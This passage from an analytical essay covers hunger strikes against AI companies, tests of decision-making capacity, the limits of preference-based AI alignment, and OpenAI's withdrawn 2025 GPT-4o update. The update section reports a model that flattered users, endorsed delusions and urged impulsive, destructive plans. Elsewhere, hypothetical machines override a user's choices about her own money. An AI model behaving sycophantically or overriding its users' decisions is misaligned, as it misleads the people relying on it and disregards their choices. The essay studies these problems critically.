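- Anthropic gives up AI work altogether and spends at least four fifths of its money lobbying for a treaty between two countries;
- governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development;
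- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States;
- someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions;
- he decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition;
- civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours;
- his health deteriorates past limits he has set.

The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid being shut down. Callender says that if Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

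In Pho's report, Callender describes death as a risk, and the last condition on his list limits how far he will let his health decline. He has also said he could go 40 days or more. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes the remark that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if it came to that. Forty days is not a safe limit, because a long fast can kill or permanently injure people before they expect it.

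### Earlier strikes, and whether a striker gains

Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He asked Anthropic's chief executive to stop developing the most advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, followed with a strike outside Google DeepMind in London. The London strike ended first, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. Neither company had responded, according to UnHerd (2026).

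British prisoners awaiting trial over protests linked to the group Palestine Action began refusing food in November 2025. Their demands included bail and an end to the government's ban on the group, and most had stopped by mid-January 2026. *The rights and health of UK hunger strikers* (2025), published in the medical journal BMJ during the strike, called for protecting both. A prison doctor may find this difficult, since a prisoner who uses his right to refuse food damages his health. Prisoners also have fewer options than Callender, who can go home, campaign by other means or see any doctor he likes.

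In *Defiance AI-o*, Wilkins quotes Reichstadter as saying that AI companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Someone who believes this has a selfish reason to want the companies to stop, but self-interest alone probably doesn't justify a hunger strike. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 100,000. The striker's own chance of survival rises by the same amount, which is too little to justify a serious risk of dying from the fast. But because about eight billion people are alive, the same reduction would save 80,000 lives on average. So the strike, if it makes sense, is an example of what Sen called commitment.

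That conclusion depends on the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody can measure. Some people who share the strikers' fears thought the 2025 strikes would mostly reach people who already agreed, in which case the true figure is close to zero. Multiplying a made-up probability by eight billion can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. A protester also has to compare a fast with ways of campaigning that endanger nobody, which may well do more good. A friend who thinks the protester has got this wrong can keep telling him so. But many capable people are wrong about tactics, and doctors and courts judge a person's capacity to decide on other grounds.

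### Four abilities

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that doctors still look for when they assess decision-making capacity:

- communicating a choice, and keeping to it long enough for others to act on it;
- understanding the relevant facts;
- appreciating that those facts apply to oneself;
- reasoning about the options, by comparing their consequences in the light of what one values.

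English law has a similar list. To have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The Act presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision alone does not show that they lack it.

The difference between understanding and appreciating mattered in two cases about gangrene. In 1978 Mary Northern, a 72-year-old in Tennessee, was lucid about most things but insisted that her gangrenous feet were only dirty. The court held that she couldn't decide about amputation. In 1994 an English judge considered the case of a 68-year-old man, known as C, who had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had once had a great career in medicine. Surgeons thought he had a 15% chance of surviving unless they amputated part of his leg. Despite his delusions about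 his past, C grasped the danger he was in. He accepted that he might die, but said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. The judge found that he could refuse, and C survived with both feet.

A diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone has decision-making capacity. When Grisso and Appelbaum tested hospital patients in 1995, about half of those with schizophrenia and three quarters of those with depression performed adequately on every ability they measured.

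A doctor assessing a hunger striker would ask what he thinks the fast will do to him, what he hopes to achieve and what would make him stop. Fearing that AI will cause human extinction wouldn't be evidence that he lacks capacity, whether or not the doctor agrees. TechSpot points out that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its share prospectus. A dangerous protest is not in itself evidence of illness, but no one can assess capacity from news reports.

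### Refusing to be saved

A capable adult may refuse treatment even when it would save their life. Courts worked out much of this principle in cases about Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood. Georgette Malette was unconscious after a car accident in Ontario when a nurse found a card in her purse refusing blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman gave her a transfusion anyway, which may well have saved her life. She sued him for battery and won $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990, though the judges accepted that he had acted in good faith and given her good medical care.

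The court didn't need to decide whether the transfusion left Malette better off. If her beliefs were true, the transfusion broke God's law and may have harmed her gravely, and if they were false, it probably gave her many more years of life. She had the right to refuse it either way, so a judge can uphold that right without a theory of well-being.

The same right covers tube feeding. In *Thor v. Superior Court* (1993), the Supreme Court of California held that Howard Andrews, a paralysed prisoner, could refuse tube feeding by a prison doctor, even if he would die without it. In 1995, an English judge reached a similar conclusion about a prisoner on hunger strike. If capable prisoners can refuse tube feeding, a capable hunger striker on a San Francisco pavement can too.

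This right doesn't oblige anyone to give a hunger striker what he demands. Scanlon worried that people with expensive tastes could "hold up" everyone else, and a hunger striker can do this more directly by making his survival depend on someone else's decision. Whether Anthropic should put a warning on its products depends on whether the warning is true and useful. Callender's hunger doesn't make the warning truer, but it may draw attention to the argument, which is a traditional purpose of such protests.

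### The Declaration of Malta

The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' organisations, adopted its Declaration of Malta on hunger strikers in 1991 and last revised it in 2017. It dealt mainly with prisoners, because governments sometimes order doctors to force-feed them. According to the Declaration, hunger strikers rarely want to die, but some are prepared to die for their aims.

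The Association expects doctors to assess a striker's capacity at the start, because a long fast can impair a person's thinking. They should talk to the striker in private, explain the likely consequences, and make sure he is acting freely. They should ask what he wants them to do if he can no longer communicate, and check every day whether he wants to continue. A doctor who can't accept the striker's refusal should say so at once and let another doctor take over.

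If he then becomes confused or unconscious, doctors should follow instructions he gave freely while he had capacity. Without instructions, they have to judge what is in his best interests, taking account of his earlier wishes and values. They may set his instructions aside if the situation has changed radically since he lost capacity. For example, if a government grants a prisoner's demands the day after he loses consciousness, letting him die would serve neither his well-being nor the cause for which he refused treatment.

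On the Association's view, doctors must never force-feed a mentally capable person, or threaten or pressure him to end his strike. The Declaration calls force-feeding inhuman and degrading even when doctors intend it to help. Under its definition, doing good for a patient includes respecting his wishes as well as promoting his welfare. This resembles Mr Justice Morgan's reading of "best interests" in the case of Mrs G, whose money went to her daughter because she would have wanted it to. But Mrs G lost nothing by it, whereas a doctor who respects a hunger striker's wishes may have to watch him die.

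Some doctors find this intolerable, arguing that a hunger striker who is kept alive can still change his mind or protest again next year. But the same argument applies to Malette and to anyone else who risks their life for a cause or belief, and it would give every government a medical reason to break a hunger strike. The argument is much stronger when there is real doubt about whether the person has the capacity to decide. In an emergency, doctors with that doubt usually keep the patient alive until they can find out.

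### What else doctors look for

A person can pass a capacity test and regret the decision days later, so doctors and judges also consider other evidence. This evidence doesn't replace the four abilities, but it can help show whether a choice is really the person's own.

**Stability over time.** Many crises pass. In 1978 Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from ending their lives in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence for stepping in when someone is in a suicidal crisis. A hunger strike at least gives strikers time to reconsider and their friends time to ask again.

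Judges can't always wait to see whether a person's beliefs will last. In 1990 an English court considered a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia who refused blood. The judge thought the boy, though intelligent, didn't grasp what dying would involve for him and his family, and authorised transfusions. At 18 the boy refused again and died. His later refusal suggests that his beliefs were firmer than the judge supposed. It doesn't prove the judge was wrong to act, because another boy might have changed his mind, and the judge had no way to tell them apart.

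Both hunger strikes continued activism the men had already begun. Reichstadter had been arrested for barricading OpenAI before his fast, as Wilkins notes, and Callender had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before his, according to Davis. A sudden break with everything a person used to care about is only a reason for friends to ask questions, because people do convert to religions and causes, sometimes quickly, and a convert's new values are as much his own as the old ones.

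**Whether the person seeks death or only risks it.** Callender's conditions for ending the fast would all leave him alive, and one of them is that his health fails. Someone who wanted to die would have no reason to set such conditions. The health condition works better if someone else monitors it, since a person who has fasted for a long time may no longer judge his own condition well.

Wanting to die doesn't automatically remove a person's capacity. In 2015 an English court heard the case of a woman, also known as C, who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and was refusing dialysis. She had lived for what she called her "sparkle", and she thought she had lost it. Psychiatrists disagreed about whether she could weigh the chance of recovery. The judge found that she could, though he added that many people might think her decision unreasonable or even immoral. Her daughters were horrified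 by her decision, but they told the court that it fitted the way she had always lived. Their testimony is the strongest kind of evidence about a person's earlier values, because they had every reason to hope for the opposite finding.

**Pressure from others.** In 1992 a pregnant English woman known as T went into hospital after a car accident. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but T had never joined the faith. After time alone with her mother, T told staff she didn't want a transfusion. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could give her blood when she became critically ill, partly because her mother's influence had undermined the refusal and partly because staff had led her to think she was unlikely to need a transfusion. Unlike Malette, who had chosen to carry her card, T may have been expressing her mother's wishes rather than her own.

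Groups can pressure people without meaning to. Another protester joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone pushed him. But any striker who posts daily updates to supporters may find it harder to stop, so friends have good reason to tell him plainly that they won't think less of him if he does. Clinics see kidney donors alone for a similar reason, to make it easier for them to back out.

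A hunger striker's willingness to stop is some evidence of commitment rather than crisis, because a protester fasts to change something and has a reason to eat once it changes. It is weaker evidence when nobody can meet the demand. A vow to fast until war ends everywhere is hard to distinguish from a decision to die. Some of Callender's conditions for stopping, such as the treaty, are very unlikely to be met. But they also include a warning that Anthropic could publish, and a change of mind about how to spend his time, which is entirely up to him. Reichstadter ended his strike although Anthropic never answered him.

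### When an illness supplies the values

All of this assumes that a person's values are their own and that only their reasoning might be faulty. Anorexia nervosa puts that assumption in doubt. People with anorexia restrict what they eat and intensely fear gaining weight, even when dangerously thin. Some can explain the danger as clearly as their doctors can.

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart (2003) interviewed ten patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and gave them a standard capacity test based on the four abilities. Most did well. They understood the illness, knew it could kill them and reasoned coherently. But their priorities had changed. Some said that being thin was more important than their health or relationships, and that they had not wanted to die but had cared more about losing weight. Tan and her colleagues called these "pathological values", meaning values that come from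 the illness, and argued that doctors should take them into account.

The further signs don't help much to distinguish a hunger strike from anorexia. Anorexia can last for decades, so a patient's refusal may be very stable. It often begins in the teens, before she has many settled adult values to compare it with. She may not want to die, and there may be nobody pressuring her. Willingness to stop is a more useful sign. A hunger striker refuses food to get something that other people could give him, whereas a patient with anorexia is afraid of the food itself, so nothing a government or company could do would make her want to eat.

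Grisso and Appelbaum replied that the existing test covers many of these patients. Someone who knows that starvation kills people but can't believe it is killing her fails the test's appreciation requirement. They are right, but their reply doesn't cover a patient who accepts that she may die and still thinks thinness is worth the risk.

English judges have dealt with such patients by asking whether they can weigh the facts. In 2012 Mr Justice Peter Jackson considered E, a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia who was refusing food. He found that her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought, so she couldn't meaningfully weigh the advantages of eating. He set aside an earlier written refusal of treatment because he thought she had probably lacked capacity then too. He authorised treatment against her will, but acknowledged that a patient like E is in a catch-22,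 because by deciding not to eat she proves that she lacks the capacity to decide.

A judge needs evidence of incapacity besides the refusal of food, or the test is a formality. For example, the patient's fear might override things she says she still wants, such as finishing her degree. She might describe the illness as a voice she can't argue with, or reason well about everything except food. A finding of incapacity doesn't settle what to do. In several later cases, judges found that patients with anorexia lacked the capacity to make decisions about food but refused to order force-feeding, because it was likely to do them more harm than good.

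The idea of pathological values is dangerous if doctors use it loosely. Soviet psychiatrists locked up political dissidents after diagnosing a form of schizophrenia whose supposed symptoms included "reformist delusions". In effect, they treated wanting to change the government as a sickness. Anyone who thinks it is mad to go hungry over AI could make the same mistake about Callender. A value isn't pathological just because it is unusual or wrong, demands sacrifice, or has a cause outside the person's control. Malette may have learnt her beliefs from parents or preachers, but she was still entitled to act on them.

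There is better evidence that a value comes from an illness when the value arrived with the illness and fades as the person recovers. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) found that, among patients admitted to hospital with eating disorders, nearly half of those who at first denied needing admission had changed their minds within two weeks. Kamryn Eddy and colleagues (2017) found that about 31% of women with anorexia had recovered after nine years and 63% after 22. A doctor who concludes after nine years that the illness is now simply who the patient is will therefore often be wrong.

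Later gratitude can't justify force by itself, though, because a hunger striker whom doctors fed against his will might also be glad, years afterwards, to be alive. A patient who recovers from anorexia can usually return to friends, studies and plans that the illness had pushed aside, whereas a force-fed striker keeps the cause he had before the fast and loses his chosen way of pursuing it. Doctors can often learn which case they are dealing with by talking to the person over several days and to people who have known them for years, but an AI assistant told of a dangerous plan usually has only what the user has typed.

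## An AI that learns a generous user's preferences

How an assistant responds to a brief request depends largely on its training, and developers base much of that training on records of human choices. In preference-based alignment, they try to build systems that satisfy the preferences people express or reveal. This works well enough when people choose for their own benefit. But some people choose to donate a kidney for someone else's benefit, and a system that treats every choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser will wrongly conclude that the donation was good for the donor.

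### From choices to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes how developers first collect people's choices between pairs of responses, then use these choices to train a second model that scores any response by predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the original model so that its responses score higher.

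To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, people usually pick the option they value more but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × score), where β is higher for people who choose more reliably. If β is 1, someone who scores one of two options one point higher will choose it 73% of the time. A learning system applies the formula in reverse, so if someone chooses one option over another 73% of the time, the system infers that the option is worth one point more to them.

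Researchers have also studied assistance games, in which a machine learns while it helps. In the version in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a human has a preference that the machine can't observe. The human acts, the machine sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, which depends on their actions and the hidden preference. So the machine does well only if it works out what the human wants. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

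In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argued that, for AI to be safe, machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. The book presents this uncertainty as crucial, since a machine that is sure of its goal has no reason to let anyone correct it. But if the human is generous, the reward that human and machine share includes other people's good, so it doesn't measure the human's own welfare.

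### Ana's gift

Suppose Ana has some money that her friend Ben badly needs. Her preference score is her own welfare plus half of Ben's.

| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Ana's preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the money | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Ana gives it to Ben | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Ana gives Ben the money. With β at 1, she would give it to him 73% of the time if the choice came up repeatedly. If she cared only about her own welfare, she would do so about 5% of the time.

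An AI that treats Ana's score as a measure of her welfare will report that she gained a point, when she actually lost three. Desire theorists face the same difficulty with the father who died for his sons, but here a firm that used such scores to measure how much its assistant benefits people would record Ana's loss as a success.

A machine that has the correct welfare figures and is instructed to maximise Ana's welfare would block the gift, because 10 is more than 7. It would be right about her welfare but would still stop her from doing what she had decided to do with her own money.

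Telling the machine to maximise everyone's welfare doesn't solve the problem either. The gift raises total welfare from 12 to 17, so the machine would hand over Ana's money even if she were selfish and refused. Russell imagines a household robot, Robbie, that tells its hungry owner, Harriet, to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. He points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so he thinks Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet in particular.

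A better machine would learn Ana's welfare and her concern for Ben separately, which takes more than one choice. Perhaps Ana cares nothing for Ben but gets such a warm glow from giving that her own welfare is 12 when she gives and 11 when she doesn't. So she would give whether she cared about Ben or only about the glow. To tell these motives apart, the machine would need to observe what Ana does when Ben could get the money from somebody else. She should be pleased if she wants him to have it, but if she wants the glow, she has missed the chance to get it by giving.

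*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a method for estimating, from records of behaviour, what each agent wants for itself and how altruistic it is. The altruism level is positive for generous agents, zero for selfish ones and negative for hostile ones. In a group of two, Ana's level would be 0.5. The method assumes that what an agent wants for itself depends only on the situation and its own actions, which is often false of friends. If Ana enjoys dinner more when Ben comes, her own enjoyment depends on what Ben does, and the method could mistake her enjoyment of his company for generosity.

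### Counting Ben twice

An assistant with many users can't give all of them everything they want. One natural way to compare outcomes is to add up everyone's scores. Suppose the assistant must choose between two outcomes for Ana and Ben, and Ben cares only about himself.

| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Ana's score | Ben's score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7.5 | 7 | 14.5 |
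| Second outcome | 8 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The second outcome has more welfare, but the first has the higher total score. Ben's welfare counts fully in his own score and at half weight in Ana's, so the machine gives a point for Ben the same weight as one and a half points for Ana. Economists and philosophers call this double counting. Ana prefers the second outcome, 10 to 7.5, so counting her concern for Ben this way favors an outcome she doesn't want.

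Russell discusses a robot that adds up two people's scores in this way, and notes that it will usually leave the nicer person with less well-being. He thinks the nicer person would be at peace with this and would even resist a transfer in their own favour. His model doesn't support that in general. Suppose a robot has ten hours of help a week to divide between Ana, the nicer of the two, and Ben. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of the hours they get, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. A robot that added up welfare would give them five hours each, while one that added up scores would give Ben six and Ana four. If Ana divided the hours herself, she would keep about six hours and forty minutes. The robot that adds up scores therefore gives away more of her share than she would, and she would prefer the equal split.

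This doesn't depend on the logarithm. When the total score is at its maximum, moving a few minutes from one person to the other barely changes it, so one score rises by about as much as the other falls. Moving minutes from Ben to Ana would lower Ben's score, so it must raise Ana's. Russell's example of a contented giver is a parent with a newborn daughter. He could be right about a parent who cares so much that the robot gives the baby everything, but most generosity is more limited than that.

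### Leaving some preferences out

The economist John Harsanyi was an influential defender of adding up people's preferences. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he held that what is good for someone can ultimately be judged only by that person's own wants. Like informed-desire theorists, he allowed for mistakes by counting only "true" preferences, those a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. But he excluded even true preferences if they came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another.

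This is convincing about sadism. By Harsanyi's own test, a sadist still benefits when he gets what he wants, but nobody owes him help getting it. Scanlon similarly thought that strangers may owe a man help getting food but not help building a monument. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) adopted the same policy for machines, saying they should "zero out" such preferences.

Removing envy from a user's preferences is harder to carry out. In *Human Compatible*, Russell notes that an Alice who cares a lot about someone but is also envious is hard to distinguish from one who cares a little and isn't envious. Suppose Ana cares about Ben at her usual rate of one half, but she also loses 0.2 points for every point by which he is ahead of her, and gains 0.2 for every point by which he is behind. Her score is then 1.2 times her own welfare plus 0.3 times Ben's. Dana has no envy and cares about Ben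 at a rate of one quarter. Since 0.3 is a quarter of 1.2, the two women will always make the same choices. A machine that removes envy should conclude that Ana cares about Ben twice as much as Dana does, but it can't infer this from their choices.

The list is also questionable. A man who wants his torturer in prison is resentful, but it isn't obvious that his wish should count for nothing. Excluding malice also doesn't prevent double counting, because Ana's feelings towards Ben are kind.

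Ronald Dworkin's exclusion does deal with this problem. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which are about a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from somebody else's. Dworkin thought this was unfair to the theatregoers, even though the motive is friendly. If we remove Ana's concern for Ben from her score, the totals in the second table go back to 11 and 12, and the machine chooses the outcome with more welfare.

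But the rule also excludes much of what people care about most, including every objection to torture from someone who isn't being tortured. Dworkin could accept this because he was asking which preferences a government may add up to justify a policy, and people can still argue about torture in other ways. A personal assistant that followed his rule would have no reason to help Ana with her gift.

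External preferences also shape personal ones. A white student who wants a place at an all-white college wants something for himself, but only because of what he thinks of black people. Chang (2000) treats such preferences as a separate problem when discussing "laundering" preferences in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Dworkin thought nobody could reliably separate personal from external preferences in practice, which was one reason he wanted individual rights that a majority can't outvote.

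### Who decides about Ben's motorcycle

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) starts from a rule about decisions, called individual sovereignty, instead of a list of bad preferences. Suppose Ben loves his motorcycle and everyone else wishes he would sell it. Under this rule, if two options differ only in what happens to Ben, society should rank them as he does, including the risks he is willing to take.

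Mori assumes that each person's score is the sum of a part about their own situation and a part about everyone else's, as Ana's is. He then proves that a society that follows the rule and is consistent about risk must maximise a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone. Roughly, this is because we can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's situation at a time, and at each step the rule makes society follow that person's own ranking, whatever others prefer. Other-regarding preferences can affect only how much weight each person gets.

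This rule excludes the neighbours' disapproval of the motorcycle, but it doesn't prevent the double counting of Ana's affection. A society can follow the rule whether it gives Ben one and a half times Ana's weight or weights them equally.

Mori's second theorem is about choosing the weights. For each person, we find out how they would trade an improvement for Ana against one for Ben. Then we take the geometric mean of these rates, which for three people means multiplying them and taking the cube root. If there are at least three people, and everyone cares at least a little about everyone else on that person's own terms, Mori proves that this is the only method that meets three conditions:

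- when a decision affects only some people, society considers only preferences about those people;
- if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too;
- it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

Mori acknowledges that society would inherit its members' prejudices, and that someone with many friends could count for more than someone with none. The effect can be large. Suppose Ana values her own welfare at twice Ben's, their friend Cara values the two equally, and Ben values Ana's at a hundredth of his own. The product of these ratios is 0.02 and its cube root is about 0.27, so society gives Ana about a quarter of Ben's weight, largely because Ben is callous.

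The method can also reject something that everyone wants, as in this case, which uses weights for three people from Mori. Ana cares about all three equally. Ben and Cara each care about Ana as much as about themselves, but only an eighth as much about each other. A gift would take 10 points from Ana and give the others 9 each. With these weights, Ana's score rises by 8 and Ben's and Cara's each rise by an eighth of a point, so all three want the gift to happen. But the geometric mean gives Ana a weight of 1 and the others a half each, so the weighted total falls by 1 and the method rejects the gift.

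A society that always honours unanimous wishes has the opposite problem. Mori reports a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio showing that its decisions depend almost entirely on people's opinions about one another. For example, if society simply adds up everyone's preferences, and a million people each care about Ana's spending one ten-thousandth as much as she does, together they have a hundred times her influence over it.

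All of this assumes that we can separate the two parts of a person's score, but Mori shows that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose three people must share three houses, and Ana always asks for house A. She may like A best, or she may prefer house C for herself but ask for A so that somebody else can have C. Whenever her house changes, someone else's does too, so no choice among these allocations can show which is true. If there is a fourth, empty house, people can move without displacing anyone, so Ana's choices reveal what she wants for herself.

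### The case for counting generosity in full

Some economists think these exclusions are a mistake. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who reviewed the experimental evidence that many people care about fairness and about how well others do. They argue that it makes little sense to design policy as if everyone cared only about their own consumption.

One argument for counting altruism is that it is a real part of what people want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi argues, much as Butler did, that parents make great sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness and not their own. Hare similarly held in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* that if a man wants above all that his children not starve after his death, it is prudent for him to pursue this, and breaking a promise to him about it harms his interests even though he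 will never know. If this is right, leaving out Ana's concern for Ben leaves out part of what she wants. But Harsanyi didn't conclude that society should add such concern to the total. By 1988 he was proposing, as Dworkin had, to leave out all external preferences.

Defenders of altruistic preferences can also deny that adding them up counts anything twice. If two people want the same park, nobody objects to counting both preferences. Likewise, on this view, Ana and Ben both want Ben to do well, so both of their preferences should count. This is a fair reply if the total is supposed to measure how much people want an outcome, but not if it is supposed to measure how well off they are.

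Double counting also doesn't arise when the total leaves out those Ana wants to help. If an assistant counts only its users, and Ana cares about farm animals or about refugees who have never used it, the animals and refugees count only because of her preferences.

Ng (1999) proposes a compromise. Society should count any happiness Ana gets from Ben's happiness, because it is part of her welfare, but leave out any concern she has for him beyond the effect on her own happiness. This is close to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. In the first table, Ana's 7 would already include any pleasure she takes in Ben's good fortune, and the half-share of Ben's welfare in her score would be the concern that society should leave out.

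Ng's rule makes sense for dividing things between people, because otherwise those with many friends get more. If ten friends each care about Ben half as much as themselves, adding up everyone's scores gives him six times the weight of a lonely stranger. But this isn't a reason to ignore Ana's concern for others when she decides what to do with her own share. A machine could divide its help by counting each person's welfare once, and then help Ana give away as much of her share as she likes. Kind people then wouldn't automatically get less.

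### Aligning an assistant with something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble begins earlier, when developers choose preferences as the target for alignment. They challenge four assumptions they find throughout the field: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

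Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual methods treat preferences as "asocial", as if each person were judging only what would be best for themselves. Other people sometimes affect our preferences only in a practical way, as when we follow a custom because it is convenient, but a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values. One could model this concern with scores that depend on other people's scores, much as Ana's does. They consider this only a partial solution, because a model of what Ana prefers doesn't show whether she came to prefer it in an acceptable way. Her score would be 12 whether she gives to Ben out of friendship or because her family taught her that her own needs don't matter.

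They also distinguish three kinds of preferences that developers easily confuse. Welfare preferences are about a person's own good, all-things-considered preferences include moral and social concerns, and elicited preferences are whatever a training method collects. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are evidence about what they would enjoy, but not about whether they think, all things considered, that such a model should exist.

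Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to train a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, and to treat preferences as information about how to help. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the person's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and may refuse to help harm others. Such an assistant would help Ana with the gift and tell her accurately what it will cost her, without needing to decide whether the gift is good for her.

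The weakness of this proposal is that people disagree about what a good assistant would do. One person may think it should question a generous gift, and another may find that insulting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and that different AI systems can have different ones. Some of them developed the idea in two 2025 papers. Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, proposed that AI systems should approximate the agreements people would reach if they had time to bargain, using quick rules when the stakes don't justify a full analysis. Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called for "thick" models of value, which would distinguish lasting values from passing preferences.

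*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes the mathematics of the assistance game, which usually assumes that a single number can represent everything the human wants. With incomplete preferences, Ana may have no settled ranking between her own security and Ben's. With non-Archimedean utilities, she may care about something, such as not betraying Ben, more than any amount of money. The single score in the tables above can't represent either attitude.

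Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI system. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Some respondents also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. The answers averaged only 40 words, and two people who classified the same sample agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Still, written instructions let people say things they can't express by choosing between two responses.

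Comparisons between an AI's replies leave out people's reasons, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, and don't let people separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it asked raters to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, and then combined their judgments into one reward. Suppose a rater, Ana, compares two replies to someone who is thinking of giving a friend a large sum. One praises the person's generosity, and the other points out that they may need the money next year. If Ana picks the praise, the developers record the same click whether she thinks generosity deserves encouragement, finds the warning condescending, or simply enjoyed reading the praise.

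## The ChatGPT update that pleased users and was withdrawn

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised almost any idea, and according to VentureBeat (2025) it supported delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

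AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the thumbs data probably added to the problem, because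 users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither statement gives the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users were pleased, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". It promised to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when user tests look good, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

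### Four ways to benefit someone

A thumbs-up is evidence that someone liked a reply, and OpenAI had relied on it too heavily as evidence that the reply was good. But a reply can be good for a user in several ways. It can:

- help them achieve a goal;
- satisfy them, so that they are pleased with it;
- protect their interests, such as their money and health;
- raise their well-being.

Suppose Leila is an accountant in a town where a smelter is poisoning children with lead. She has enough savings to live on for four months. She tells an AI assistant that she is going to resign on Monday and campaign against the smelter full time, and asks it to say that this is a great plan.

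Praise would probably satisfy her at first and lead her to click thumbs-up that evening. The satisfaction may not last, since even flattered users can find the flattery unpleasant.

Whether praise helps her depends on her goal. If she has already decided and wants courage for a difficult conversation with her manager, praise may be what she needs. If she wants to close the smelter, she needs to know when the council will vote on its permit. If the vote is a year away, her money will run out eight months before it, and she would do more for the campaign by going part-time. If the vote is in six weeks, leaving now could be the best thing she can do.

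Resigning is bad for her interests no matter when the vote is, because she will lose her salary and may have trouble finding another job. An assistant that considered only her interests would suggest unpaid leave or try to talk her out of the plan. If she had inherited a fortune, it would have little reason to object, even though her goal and request would be the same.

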